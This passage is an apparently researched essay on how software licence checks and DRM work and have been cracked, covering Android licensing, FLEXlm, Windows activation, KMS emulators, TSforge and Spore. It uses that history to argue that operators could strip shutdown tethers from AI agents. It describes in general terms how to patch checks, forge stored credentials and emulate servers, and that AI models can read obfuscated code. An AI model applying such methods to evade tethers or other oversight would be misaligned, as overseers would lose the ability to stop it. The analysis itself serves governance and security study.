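# Software licence checks, online DRM and how they were cracked, and what this predicts for AI agents tethered to an owner

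## How a licence check works and why the machine's owner can remove it

A licence check is code in a program that determines whether this copy may run on this machine. Commercial software sellers have used these checks for about forty years, at first to stop customers passing copies to friends, and later also to enforce subscriptions and trial periods. Many current ones are phone-home checks, which repeatedly contact a server run by the seller or its agent so that the seller can withdraw permission it granted earlier. Digital rights management (DRM) is the broader term for technical measures that restrict how a buyer can use a copy of a program, song or film. People who control their own computers have been removing licence checks for as long as sellers have written them.

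An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that carries out tasks on its own, such as sending messages or writing software. Some proposals for governing agents would have an agent stop when its link to a responsible owner lapses. A mechanism that does this is called a tether. A tether is technically similar to a phone-home check and has the same problem. A distant party may be unable to stop a program by withdrawing permission if the operator (the person or organisation that runs the program) also controls the machine it runs on.

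### One check from start to finish

Google's licensing service for Android apps is a good example because Google has published a description of every step. A developer who sells an app through Google's store can add a library of ready-made code that checks whether the person using the phone has bought the app. The code sends a query to Google's licence server, a computer that issues permissions to run software and can withhold their renewal.

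The app contacts the server through the store's program on the phone. As Google explains in Android Developers' *Licensing Overview*, the app gives this program its own name and a nonce (a number used only once). The program adds information about the user and the device, such as the account name, and sends the request to the server. The server looks the user up in its purchase records and replies. Android Developers' *LVL Classes and Interfaces* lists the reply's fields as a result code, the same nonce, the app's name and version, an identifier for the user and a timestamp.

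The server then signs the answer. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, which here stays on Google's server. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since. The developer has put the public key in the app, so the app can verify the signature. The app also checks that the nonce in the answer matches the one it sent, so a recording of an earlier answer will not pass.

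Google's server reports whether the user has a licence, and a part of the app called the policy decides how to respond. Android Developers' *Adding Client-Side License Verification to Your App* describes two policies that Google supplies. The default policy stores a favourable answer on the phone and accepts it until a validity period runs out. The stored answer is therefore a lease, a permission that expires at a set time unless the server renews it. If the phone is offline when the lease ends, the policy can allow a short grace period. The strict policy stores nothing and lets the app run only if the server confirms the licence at that moment, so it locks out a paying customer who has no network connection.

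Either way, the app finishes by calling one of two functions, `allow` or `dontAllow`. The purchase records and the cryptography are used only to choose which one the phone executes.

### Four places where the check can fail

The phone belongs to its user, so the attacker a licence check has to stop can be the machine's owner. In most computer security, the owner defends the machine against outsiders. Specialists in software protection call an attack by the owner a "man-at-the-end" attack, which *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) defines as one where the attacker has full control over both the software and the machine. A licence check has four weak points against such an attacker.

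The first is **the decision in the code**. A processor executes whatever instructions the program file contains, and the operator can change the file. Someone who finds the point where the program either continues or stops can alter it so that the program always continues. A modified copy with the licence check removed or disabled is called a crack. The attacker can change either the stored file or the program's memory while it runs. *VirtSC* (2019) calls the first static tampering and the second dynamic tampering.

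Sellers use anti-tamper code to hide or guard a licence check so that it is hard to find and remove. In one method, self-checksumming, small routines called guards compute a checksum over the program's own code and react if it has changed. But the guards are also code on the operator's machine, so an attacker can remove them too. A seller can add guards that check other guards, which makes removal take longer, but the attacker still has all the code.

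The second weak point is **the stored credential**. The program keeps its proof of permission, such as a key file or the date of the last successful check, on a disk that the operator can read and write. The operator can edit this proof, copy it to another machine, or restore an old version. Google's default policy encrypts the stored response with a key derived partly from the device, which makes editing harder and makes a copy useless on a different phone.

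Restoring an old version is harder to prevent. The 2008 cryptography paper *One-Time Programs*, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, starts from the observation that no software can limit how often it runs, since a user can always copy it and run it again. If the operator restores the whole machine, including its clock, to its state on the first day of a thirty-day lease, the program cannot tell that a month has passed, because its record of that month has been erased too.

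Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a hardware device that holds two secret keys and a single tamper-proof bit. When a user requests one key, the device releases it, flips the bit and never releases the other. A program compiled to work with a set of these devices needs one key for each bit of its input, so after one run the user can no longer get all the keys for a different input. The device is simple, but nobody sells it. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a Cryptography Engineering blog post, gives the lack of this hardware as the likely reason that one-time programs are not in use. The post describes later research on building them from secure components already inside phones and cloud services.

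**The server's answer** comes third. A bypass leaves the program intact and feeds its licence check false answers from outside. One kind is a server emulator, a substitute server that the user runs to give the answers the real one would. If the real server sends a plain "yes", the substitute can send the same. Google's signature prevents this because the substitute does not have the private key, and the nonce stops the substitute from replaying a genuine answer.

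The last is **the machine's report about itself**. Many licences cover one particular machine. Activation, a one-time exchange with the seller that ties a licence to a machine, requires the program to identify the machine it is on, usually from a serial number or the address of a network card. The program gets this information from the operating system, which the operator controls. If the machine reports a false identity, the server can send a genuine reply with a valid signature, but one based on false information. This too is a bypass. The date is also part of the machine's report, since the program reads it from the machine's clock. Chips that guard their own keys can make such reports much harder to forge, but ordinary computers have long run licence checks without using them.

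A signature that nobody can forge still gives little protection, because it protects the server's answer only on its way to the program. Once the answer arrives, the program runs a procedure that ends in "valid" or "invalid", and the operator can change what the program does after "invalid". The operator can also change the public key, which is just data in the program file. The signature does shut out the server emulator, which leaves the attacker with the harder work of making a crack.

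Google acknowledged this in August 2010, after someone published a way round its new licensing service. In Android Developers Blog's *Licensing Server News* (2010), the company replied that the attacks so far had hit apps whose developers had done nothing to disguise their code, and conceded that full protection is "never possible in any system that runs third-party code". A week later, in *Securing Android LVL Applications*, the Google engineer Johns (2010) told developers to treat any code on a computer the user controls as untrusted. The one exception Johns made was a check by the seller's own server. If that server is secure and refuses to supply content without a valid licence, even an expert cannot get round the check. This only helps when the program needs something from the server, such as a server-held function, a part of its real work that is done only on the seller's machines.

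### One crack serves everyone

Very few phone owners could carry out any of these attacks, but that should give a seller little comfort. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, explains why. It uses "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital goods without permission, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. It assumes that some fraction of users will get hold of any widely distributed item in a form that permits copying, that users will copy what they can if it interests them, and that fast connections link users.

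If these assumptions hold, a protection scheme only has to fail once to become ineffective. One expert makes an unprotected copy, and everybody else copies that without having to break the protection. It therefore doesn't matter how skilled the average user is or how many users the protection would stop.

Biddle and colleagues also proposed a test for the schemes themselves, which they called "break once, break everywhere". A scheme fails the test if what an attacker learns from breaking one copy lets every other user break theirs. Their example of a failure was DVD encryption. The code that defeated it spread across websites and even onto T-shirts, although American law made it a crime to develop such tools. Johns's advice to Android developers is in effect a defence against this kind of failure. Each developer should write the licence check differently, so that attackers must crack every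 app separately, and change it with each release, so that they must start again. A single crack is still enough to break every copy of any one version of an app.

According to the paper, a scheme that ties a program to one machine must meet two conditions. The operator must not be able to fake the machine's identity (the fourth weak point above), and the code that performs the check must be hard to alter (the first). Biddle and colleagues thought this problem was easier to solve than protecting a song or film, which also requires keeping secrets in the player hidden from its owner. But they observed that attackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to that time.

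They supported their argument with examples but did not measure how fast copies spread, though they said such measurements would be useful. They also described two exceptions. If people share only within small groups that have no contact with one another, each group needs its own expert, and even a weak scheme works well. Companies are the other exception, because most of them try to stay within the law and police their own networks. Both exceptions also apply to AI agents. A firm with auditors and a reputation has reasons to leave a tether in place however weak it is. An anonymous operator has no such reasons and only needs to download a copy with the tether already removed.

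### Whether a program can hide its own workings

All this assumes somebody can find the check. A seller can try to hide it with obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. If obfuscation worked perfectly, the seller could mix the check into the rest of the program so thoroughly that nobody could separate them, and the first weak point would disappear.

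*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a paper first presented in 2001) proves that no method of scrambling code can turn every program into a "virtual black box". A scrambled program meets that standard if anything an attacker can efficiently work out from its code, they could also efficiently work out by just feeding the program inputs and looking at the outputs. If some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as cryptographers usually assume, there are programs whose source code an attacker can reconstruct from any working version, even though the inputs and outputs alone would reveal practically nothing. This holds even if the scrambling can take unlimited computing time.

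The proof depends on the difference between being able to query a program and having a copy of it. Suppose program A contains two long random strings, a secret input and a secret output. It returns the secret output when given the secret input, and zero otherwise. Program B runs any program it is given on A's secret input, and returns 1 if the result is A's secret output. Someone who can only query A and B learns almost nothing, because the chance of guessing the secret input is negligible. Someone with a copy of A can give it to B and get a 1, however scrambled the copy is, because it must still do what A does. The rest of the proof combines the two programs into one and extends the leak to the whole source code.

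The theorem rules out a universal guarantee that programs can be hidden, but leaves open whether particular programs can be, or whether weaker kinds of hiding might be enough. It does not imply that a given licence check is easy to find, and Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". Some very simple functions can be hidden, including one that recognises a single secret password. Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argue that most programs of interest probably cannot be hidden, at least when the attacker starts with some related information. Hiding a password would not protect a licence check, because the attacker could remove the comparison without learning the password.

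Indistinguishability obfuscation is the weaker kind of hiding that has attracted most work. It guarantees only that if two programs of the same size do exactly the same thing, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build it on assumptions that cryptographers consider sound, but *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) points out that such constructions would not withstand a quantum computer. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one large source of inefficiency, but its June 2026 revision still describes the technique as "far from practical". PSE's 2026 goal for its implementation project, *Machina iO*, is to obfuscate programs with inputs of 64 bits or more, where 64 bits is the length of eight typed characters.

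Even a perfect obfuscator would not fix the second weak point. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an obfuscated program can run any number of times, so an operator could still return it to its state on a day when its permission was valid.

### Why the number of attackers matters

No general guarantee is available, so protection in practice is a matter of cost and delay. *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* takes the seller's view that a protection works if it saves more income than it costs to deploy, and that delaying attackers may be enough. How long the delay lasts depends on how hard the protection is to break and how many people can attack it.

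Suppose each skilled attacker has a 1% chance per week (an invented figure) of breaking a scheme, independently of the others. The chance that the scheme survives $t$ weeks against $n$ attackers is $0.99^{nt}$, because every attacker must fail in every week.

| Attackers | Broken within one week | Survives twelve weeks | Even odds of a break after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 79% | 34 weeks |
| 20 | 18% | 9% | 3.4 weeks |
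| 200 | 87% | practically nil | 2.4 days |

The lock is the same in every row. Suppose the seller makes it ten times harder to crack, so that each attacker's weekly chance of success falls to 0.1%. Against 200 attackers, it then has a 9% chance of surviving twelve weeks, the same as the original lock against 20. Making the lock ten times harder to crack therefore has the same effect as leaving it unchanged and having a tenth as many attackers. Surviving here means that no attacker succeeds, because by the darknet argument only the first success matters.

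Real attackers are not independent. They publish methods and help one another, which shortens the time needed to break a protection. But an obstacle that defeats one good analyst may well defeat the next, so the two-hundredth attacker adds less than the second. Even so, protections generally last longer when fewer people are able to break them. This may explain why some have outlasted what their design would suggest. Denuvo, an anti-tamper product for games, has for long stretches faced only a handful of people able to break it.

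That scarcity of skill may not last, because AI systems have begun to read compiled programs well. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models two small programs that human analysts had worked through in an earlier study, and scored both groups on the same seven points of understanding. Three models came within one point of the best humans on both programs, and the AI agents were far faster than the humans. One of the three, Kimi K3, has open weights, so anyone can download and run it, and no company can refuse an attacker access. Obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code, may not stop such systems for long either. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) found, on a purpose-built benchmark, that models trained to reason step by step kept up their performance under severe obfuscation.

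Cracking a commercial product is harder than understanding a small exercise. The agents in the first study only had to read code, not alter it, and they read large parts of the program at once, which becomes difficult as programs grow. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% to 39.1% of them, depending on the group, were too long for a model that can take in a million tokens (fragments of text) at a time. They expect larger programs to require agents that choose what to read and keep lasting notes on what they have found.

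## Licence servers and Windows activation

Makers of professional software, such as programs for designing chips or buildings, adopted elaborate licence checks early. One copy of such a program could cost more than the computer it ran on, so a customer who bought one copy and installed ten could cost the seller a lot of money. Sellers tried to prevent this with hardware keys and later with licence servers on their customers' networks. Microsoft then used licence servers for Windows on a far larger scale.

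### Dongles and floating licences

A dongle is a small hardware device that the seller ships with the program and the customer plugs into the computer. The program queries the dongle at start-up, and often again while running, and stops if it doesn't get the right answer. The customer can therefore copy the program onto other computers but can use it only on the one with the dongle. Simple dongles return a fixed number, while better ones use a secret key that never leaves the device to compute a fresh answer each time, so a recording of earlier answers is useless.

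Even a good dongle does not prevent an ordinary crack, which makes the program ignore the dongle's answer. An attacker who knows which answers the program expects can also write software that imitates the dongle. Some sellers responded by moving part of the program's real work, such as a calculation, into the dongle, much like a function held on a server. This is harder to get round, but a cheap chip can do only a little of the work, and an attacker who records enough inputs and outputs may be able to reconstruct a simple calculation.

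Dongles were also a poor fit for firms with many occasional users. A firm with a hundred engineers who each use a program for an hour a week does not want to buy a hundred dongles, or to buy five and have people queue for them. A floating licence solves this by letting any employee use the program, as long as the number using it at once stays within what the firm has bought. FLEXlm, now called FlexNet Publisher, became the standard system for this. The *FLEXlm End User Manual* calls it the most popular licence manager in the software industry.

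To make what administrators call a checkout, a program that uses FLEXlm first reads a licence file, a text file from the seller with the licence server's address. It then contacts a manager process on that server, which directs it to another process that handles only that seller's products. The seller's process counts the licences in use and grants or denies the request. A module inside the program then allows or blocks the requested feature.

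The licence file also lists what the firm has bought. Each entry has a key computed from the entry and the server's hardware identity, so an administrator cannot change 20 licences to 200, or move the file to another server, without making the key invalid. But the firm owns all the machines, so it can still crack the program, or give a second server the first one's identity so that one licence file works on both. Someone who works out how the seller computes its keys can write new licence files for any of that seller's customers.

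### Heartbeats, timeouts and borrowing

After a program checks out a licence, it and the server exchange regular messages, called heartbeats, to show that they are still in contact. Flexera's *Heartbeat mechanism does not seem to be active after connection* explains that a program that connects only to read information, without checking out a licence, gets no heartbeat, and that its connection closes after two hours of inactivity.

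A program can take much longer than its heartbeat interval to detect that its server has gone. On the product's support forum, Daniel (2008), a developer testing the feature, set the program to check every 20 seconds, with one retry after 10 seconds. It took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to time out. Someone replied that the software does not allow heartbeats less than 30 seconds apart, which accounts for only a small part of the delay.

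According to the *FLEXlm End User Manual*, if the seller's process on the server dies, all users lose their licences, but their programs do not suddenly stop. The programs normally get their licences back when the process restarts, and may exit if it stays down. This is sensible for a firm whose engineers have hours of unsaved work, but it means that a program can keep running after its licence has lapsed, sometimes for a long time.

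If someone leaves the program idle, a timeout lets the server take back the licence and give it to a colleague. *Timeout Functionality Explained*, by Revenera, which now sells the product, gives 15 minutes as the shortest idle period allowed by default.

Borrowing is for people who have no connection, such as an engineer taking a laptop to a building site. The server marks one licence as in use for a fixed period and gives the laptop a lease for that time. The *FLEXlm End User Guide* (2004) lists a setting that caps the lease length in hours. The server cannot withdraw the lease while the laptop is away.

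These systems sometimes fail for customers who have paid. OriginLab's *I get a "Lost connection to lmgrd, heartbeat timeout expired"*, a support page for a data-analysis program, shows a licence server's log after the seller's process lost contact with the manager process. The seller's process shut itself down because the log recorded 16,528 seconds without contact, more than four and a half hours, and the limit was 300 seconds. OriginLab says the likely cause is a firewall blocking network traffic. To limit such failures, FLEXlm lets a firm run three servers and keep working as long as any two are up. Autodesk's *Licensing Glossary* describes another arrangement, in which several servers each hold a fixed share of the licences and the other servers keep working if one fails.

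### Why most firms paid

An administrator was well placed to defeat these checks, but most firms had other reasons to pay. Contracts for business software commonly give the seller a right to audit the customer. A firm that fails an audit may face a large bill or a lawsuit, and any employee who leaves on bad terms can report the firm. A firm running a crack also cannot easily ask the seller for help with a fault, and each update may undo the crack. According to Windows Central, Microsoft is often unlikely to detect an individual who uses an unlicensed copy of Windows today, but a business whose technical staff do the same takes a greater risk.

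For firms like these, a licence server works partly as a meter. The 2004 FLEXlm guide lists settings for a usage log and for "overdraft", which lets a firm run more copies than it has bought, up to a limit. A seller that permits overdraft has decided to count the extra copies and charge for them later. A strict limit is also useful, because it stops a firm with twenty licences from running a twenty-first copy by accident. To run that copy anyway, somebody in the firm has to tamper with the software on purpose, which the firm would find hard to explain to an auditor or a court.

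It is hard to know how many firms did so, because the organisations that publish estimates have an interest in the result. The best-known figures came from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies that has included Microsoft. It used surveys to estimate how much software was on the world's computers, subtracted what companies had sold, and counted the difference as unlicensed. Any error in the surveys carried over into the result. Revenera also publishes surveys of unlicensed use, and it sells tools for detecting it. Counting each unlicensed copy as a lost sale at full price overstates the loss, because many users would otherwise have chosen a free program or gone without.

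### Windows XP and the leaked key

Windows XP, released in 2001, brought activation to home computers. The PC combined its product key with information about its hardware, and the result was sent to Microsoft over the internet or given by the customer over the phone. If the same key was used on too many machines, Microsoft could refuse it.

Large companies did not want to activate thousands of PCs one at a time, so Microsoft gave them volume keys that let Windows XP skip activation. Anyone else who had such a key could skip it too. *Windows XP gratis* (2026), a German retrospective, describes how a single leaked corporate key defeated the protection. People who avoided paying for XP in the early 2000s very probably used the same key as millions of others.

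Nobody needed to crack the program to do this, because Microsoft had built in an exemption for customers it trusted, and anyone could claim it by typing a short string of characters. Microsoft could block a key once it knew about the leak, but the block would reach a PC that never contacted Microsoft only through an update, which the owner could choose not to install.

The activation servers became a problem for paying customers too. TechPowerUp reports that Microsoft shut down online activation for XP, although customers could still activate it by smartphone as late as 2020. Hobbyists later used code from Microsoft's phone-activation app to make a small program that activates XP without any outside contact. By then this was useful to people with genuine copies, such as owners of old machines who needed to reinstall XP.

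### The cost of a false refusal

Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA) was Microsoft's attempt to find unlicensed copies of Windows that were already running. It checked whether a copy was genuine and reported the result to Microsoft. The Register's *Windows Genuine Advantage cries wolf (again)* (2007) reported that, over one weekend in August 2007, WGA flagged thousands of customers' copies of Windows as pirated when the customers sought updates.

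According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, somebody had sent unfinished code to the live servers by mistake. The servers had not yet received a related change to product key encryption, so they rejected valid requests. Staff fixed activation in under thirty minutes by restoring the old code. They expected this to fix WGA's validation service too, but it did not, and they lacked the monitoring to notice. Customer support then made things worse by telling some people, after the problem was over, that it might last until Tuesday.

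On Windows Vista, then the newest version, a failed validation switched off the Aero graphical interface and a feature that speeds up the computer. The built-in security program still found every threat but removed only severe ones. Windows withheld optional updates but still provided security updates, and it displayed a desktop message saying that the copy was not genuine. The failure did not start the countdown to compulsory activation, so nobody risked losing the use of the computer.

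Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) reports that fewer than 12,000 systems were affected and gives start and end times 19 hours and 45 minutes apart. Computerworld's *Vista, XP owners considered pirates after WGA meltdown* reported that many customers were enraged. In a comment on Microsoft's explanation, a software consultant in Germany wrote that he had accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his licence key. He then spent two hours on the phone and online trying to fix the fault, but nobody he spoke to knew about it. He questioned whether to keep developing for Windows after more than twenty years of working with Microsoft.

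In *Windows Genuine Advantage Outage*, the independent analyst Cherry (2007) criticises Microsoft for refusing to call the failure an outage. Microsoft's reason was that it had designed WGA to treat every copy as genuine whenever the servers were unreachable, so a true outage would have harmed no one. The servers were instead running and returning wrong results. One reader concluded that Microsoft could have spared its customers by disconnecting the servers during the repair.

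A rule that accepts every copy when the licence server does not respond protects honest customers during an outage. It also lets a PC's owner avoid the check by blocking the connection, because the program cannot distinguish a blocked connection from a dead server. The opposite rule refuses every copy that tries to check in during an outage. The designer of a tether for AI agents has to make the same choice. Leases are a compromise, because they allow use without contact with the server for a fixed time.

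Even rare errors can affect many users in a system this large. Neowin's *Microsoft moves Windows licensing to Azure confidential computing, enhancing security* reports that Microsoft's licensing service now handles billions of requests a day. At two billion, wrongly refusing one request in a million would mean 2,000 false refusals a day. Most would affect people who had paid, because those who remove or fool the check never see its refusals.

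### KMS, a lease with a heartbeat

For firms, Microsoft replaced the volume keys that had leaked with the Key Management Service (KMS). A firm runs its own licence server, called a KMS host, which its PCs contact to activate. The host needs a special key and has to activate with Microsoft itself. Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning* says that one such key can activate up to six hosts and that a firm has to request more if it needs them.

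When a PC contacts the KMS host, the host adds the PC's identifier to a list of machines that have contacted it in the past 30 days. The host then sends back the number of machines on the list, and the PC activates if that number is high enough. Windows PCs need a count of at least 25, while Windows servers and the volume editions of Office need at least five. According to Petri's *Unlocking the Power of Microsoft KMS*, Microsoft set these minimums mainly to discourage individuals from running a KMS host for a few machines of their own.

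Activation lasts for 180 days. The PC tries to renew it every seven days, and each success starts a new 180-day period. According to Microsoft's documentation for administrators, a PC that fails to renew for the whole period gets another 30 days of grace, after which Windows starts displaying notifications. A PC that can no longer reach its activation host therefore runs for about seven months before its user sees any consequence.

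| System | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| FlexNet | Shortest time between heartbeats | 30 seconds |
| FlexNet | Shortest idle time before the server takes a licence back, by default | 15 minutes |
| KMS | Time between attempts to renew | 7 days |
| KMS | Lease | 180 days |
| KMS | Grace period after the lease | 30 days |

The long lease suits a firm whose employees travel with laptops or whose server breaks down. It would also give an operator months of use after permission had ended, even if nobody attacked the system. But attackers did not need to wait for the lease to run out, because KMS has a more basic weakness, which is that the same firm owns both the host and the computers it activates. Microsoft approves the host once and plays no part in the weekly renewals.

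People who wanted free copies of Windows wrote server emulators that took the host's place. They could do this because Microsoft gives its customers the host software, which must contain whatever is needed to produce an answer that Windows accepts. Google's Android service avoids this problem by keeping its signing key on Google's own server. The minimum of 25 machines does not stop an emulator, because the PC learns the count from the host, and a false host can report any number. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11*, an article from July 2026, describes a common version in which the false server runs on the user's own computer and simply approves the request.

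gHacks' *Hackers claim to have cracked Microsoft's software licensing protection almost entirely* reports that in late 2024 a group that makes unofficial activation tools said this KMS method had worked for at least 17 years. That takes it back to 2007, when Windows Vista, the first version to use KMS, went on general sale. CNews' *Microsoft убивает самый простой способ пиратской активации Windows* (2026) calls it the simplest way to activate a pirated copy and says it is widely used in Russia.

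Another attack, KMS38, changed the length of the lease by giving false information to a Windows component that helps decide whether a PC qualifies for an upgrade. According to Neowin's *Microsoft axes popular free Windows 11/10 KMS activation hack*, this extended the 180-day activation period to 19 January 2038, the last date that a common computer time format can represent. The method used no server, real or fake, and the PC did not need to renew its lease because its own record showed the lease as valid until 2038.

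### TSforge and activation by telephone

In February 2025 the same group, Massgrave, released a more general method called TSforge. Android Authority's *This open-source tool can activate practically every Windows and Office release* (2025) reports that TSforge can activate every edition of Windows since Windows 7 and every version of Office since 2013. It also unlocks the paid security updates for old versions of Windows whose ordinary support has ended.

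Windows keeps its activation records in two protected local stores. TSforge writes forged data to them, so Windows accepts a false product key or a false confirmation that Microsoft has activated the machine, as TechSpot explains. The activation lasts indefinitely and needs no online check or renewal, according to Notebookcheck. TSforge attacks the stored credential and leaves the licence check as Microsoft wrote it, but the check gives the wrong result because it reads forged records.

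The Massgrave group called the licensing system in modern Windows well designed and advanced, and the one in Windows XP "poorly designed". The better design took more work to understand, but once somebody understood it, the same method worked on well over a decade of Microsoft's products.

Part of the reason is that Windows must be able to activate offline. HotHardware's *Microsoft Ends This Decades-Old Offline Activation Method For Windows* describes the telephone system that Microsoft had run since Windows XP. Customers could activate an offline computer by calling an automated line and exchanging long strings of numbers with it. This mattered to research laboratories and factories that keep computers off all outside networks for security.

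In telephone activation, the PC displays an installation code, and Microsoft supplies a confirmation code for the customer to type in. Microsoft controls who gets a confirmation code, but the PC alone checks the code, stores the result and reads it back later. An isolated PC cannot verify the stored result with a server.

Microsoft could have closed this opening by requiring every copy to confirm its licence online from time to time, but that would have locked out the isolated machines that telephone activation was meant to serve. As long as Windows allows activation on machines that never go online, a forged activation record can look the same as a real one. Securing Microsoft's servers cannot prevent this, because the forged record is never sent to them.

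### What Microsoft has changed since

On 3 December 2025, Microsoft began moving its automated telephone activation to a website. To get a code, customers now have to pass a test designed to stop automated requests and sign in with an account, although Microsoft says it does not link the account to the licence. They can do this on another device, so the PC can stay offline. The new system makes it harder to collect genuine codes in bulk. Red Hot Cyber's *Microsoft Shifts Activation Process* (2025) notes that during the Windows 8 era people could reuse some corporate keys many times by phone, because the keys' activation limits were so high. The new system does not prevent people from forging local activation records, which need no code from Microsoft.

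Microsoft also closed the 2038 loophole. In January 2024 it removed the upgrade component from its installation discs, so that major updates reset the false lease, and in autumn 2025 it disabled the function. Neowin found no mention of the second change in the release notes for the November update. Massgrave told users to switch to TSforge or to a method based on the PC's hardware identity, both of which still worked.

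One variant of TSforge stopped working in 2025. IT Services Circle, in *Why Windows 11 Activation Fails*, relays Massgrave's own account that a programming mistake in a Windows update caused the failure. The new code used the memory addresses of two pieces of data instead of the data itself, so the result of a calculation kept changing. IT Services Circle thinks the change was too clumsy to have been deliberate. Massgrave reported the bug to Microsoft and released a replacement method.

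The most ambitious change is to KMS. On 22 July 2026, Microsoft announced that KMS hosts would have to prove their identity with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the computer's motherboard. In a process called remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of what software the host is running, and Microsoft checks it before the host may activate any PCs. Microsoft described the older form of KMS as "vulnerable to spoofing" because it relies on software alone. According to Petri's *Microsoft to Add TPM-Based Attestation to Secure Windows KMS Activation*, Windows Server 2025 would start showing administrators in August 2026 whether their hosts were ready. Attestation becomes compulsory with the next long-term release of Windows Server, for which Microsoft gave no date in July.

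Reporters disagreed about how this would affect unlicensed copies. TechSpot's *Microsoft is using TPM chips to crack down on pirated Windows activations* (2026) said it might end the form of KMS piracy in which a PC contacts a fake server every six months. Notebookcheck argued that it would not, because the new rule applies to the KMS host and a fake host lacks the component that performs the check.

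Notebookcheck has the better argument, based on what Microsoft has announced so far. A rule that stops genuine host software from running on unapproved hardware does not affect emulators written by others. It does make it harder to copy a genuine host or run one without a licence. Unlicensed hosts are a real threat, since gHacks reports that Massgrave's method also covers the keys that turn a server into a KMS host. To block the emulators, Windows on each PC would have to refuse to activate without proof that Microsoft had approved the host. Attackers would then have to alter Windows itself or, as TSforge already does, forge its records.

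Microsoft has also strengthened its own licensing servers. Neowin reports that the servers now process data inside isolated areas of the processor and store their keys in hardened devices that can erase the keys if someone tampers with the hardware. This protects Microsoft's keys from theft, but TSforge and the KMS emulators work entirely on machines that Microsoft does not control.

### Whether Microsoft tolerated copying by individuals

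A common explanation for this history is that Microsoft never tried very hard to stop individuals. PC manufacturers pay Microsoft for Windows on each machine they sell, and firms pay because Microsoft can audit them. Home users who copy Windows still learn to use it and may later buy other products. An anonymous reader's comment on TechPowerUp makes this case, and adds that Microsoft now makes money from home users through subscriptions, its app store and advertising inside Windows.

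In 1998 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, said at the University of Washington that if people in China were going to steal software, Microsoft wanted them to steal its own, and that it would work out how to collect the money later. The remark was about China in 1998, but it shows that Microsoft's leadership had thought about unpaid copies as future sales.

Some of Microsoft's later conduct also fits. Massgrave's tools are on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft has owned since 2018. Android Authority pointed out in 2025 that Microsoft could remove them at any time and had not. It also repeated reports that Microsoft support staff had used them to activate customers' PCs when the official methods failed. DragonSlayer101 notes in *Your pirated copy of Windows might have just stopped working* that copies activated with KMS38 received every official update. And when a KMS lease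 expires, Windows only shows a series of notifications, though Microsoft could have made it stop working.

WGA switched off features on home PCs as well as office ones, which is evidence against the idea that Microsoft was happy for individuals to copy Windows. If it had been, it would have had little reason to build WGA, or to keep it after the embarrassment of 2007. The end of KMS38 also hurt individuals, but it is weaker evidence because Microsoft removed the component it relied on in steps over almost two years and left two other methods working.

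The needs of paying customers could also explain much of Microsoft's apparent tolerance of piracy. Microsoft exempted corporate copies of XP from activation because firms objected to activating every machine. It put KMS hosts on customers' networks and made the leases long so that a broken server would not stop an office. It also offered telephone activation for isolated machines. Attackers exploited all three, and closing any of them would have inconvenienced paying customers. The tools on GitHub are also weaker evidence of tolerance than they seem, because people had already copied them elsewhere and would have kept sharing them even if Microsoft had removed them.

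The need to serve paying customers explains the large openings better than a policy of tolerance does. Tolerance more convincingly explains why Microsoft did not take easy steps against individuals, such as removing the tools from its own site, which would at least have made them harder to find. Microsoft could forgo these steps because an unlicensed copy of Windows cost it at most one sale, and manufacturers and firms kept paying. An AI agent running without its tether could do far more harm, so a regulator could not accept the same failure rate.

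## Games that needed a constant connection

Microsoft had to let Windows run on machines that never went online, and attackers exploited this. By about 2010, however, game publishers could expect most buyers to have broadband, and some began to require a connection throughout play, even for people playing alone.

Some of these games used the server only to give permission to play, so the whole game was on the buyer's computer. Others relied on the server for a function the game needed, so a copy with the licence check removed was still incomplete. These games generally took longer to crack, but how much longer depended on how hard the missing part was to replace.

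### Spore's limit on installations

Electronic Arts (EA) released Spore in September 2008 with a DRM system, SecuROM, that required online activation and limited each copy to three computers, but did not need a constant connection. Infopackets' *Spore's Anti-Piracy Measures Incite...Piracy* explains that buyers who reached the limit had to phone EA to request more activations. According to EA, only 14% of buyers had activated the game on more than one machine, and 0.4%, or around 1,700 people, had tried to activate it on more than three.

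A copy of Spore without the DRM appeared within 24 hours, and people downloaded 500,000 pirated copies in ten days, according to BBC figures repeated in Digital Trends' *Spore Is Most Pirated PC Game Of 2008*. Engadget's *Spore tops list of most pirated PC games of 2008* (2008) reported that by December the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak put the total at 1.7 million. The Sims 2, also from EA, came second with 1.15 million. EA had already objected to such early counts, pointing out in a statement quoted in The Escapist's *Spore Most Pirated Game of 2008?* that not every download is a working copy.

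Engadget suggested that the strict DRM had caused extra piracy. The ranking is not enough to establish whether it did, because Spore was one of the year's biggest releases, with two million copies sold, and popular games attract pirates anyway. The ranking does show that the limit failed to prevent copying on a huge scale. Paying customers, including many who would never have needed a fourth computer, were angry about the limit and objected that EA had sold them something closer to a rental.

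EA apologised and raised the limit within the month, but a customer sued three days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spore SecuROM copy protection system draws lawsuit* (2008). For The Sims 3, EA went back to a simple serial code. Studio head Rod Humble told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that the code would not leave players "concerned about authorization server access in the distant future".

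### What Ubisoft's games fetched during play

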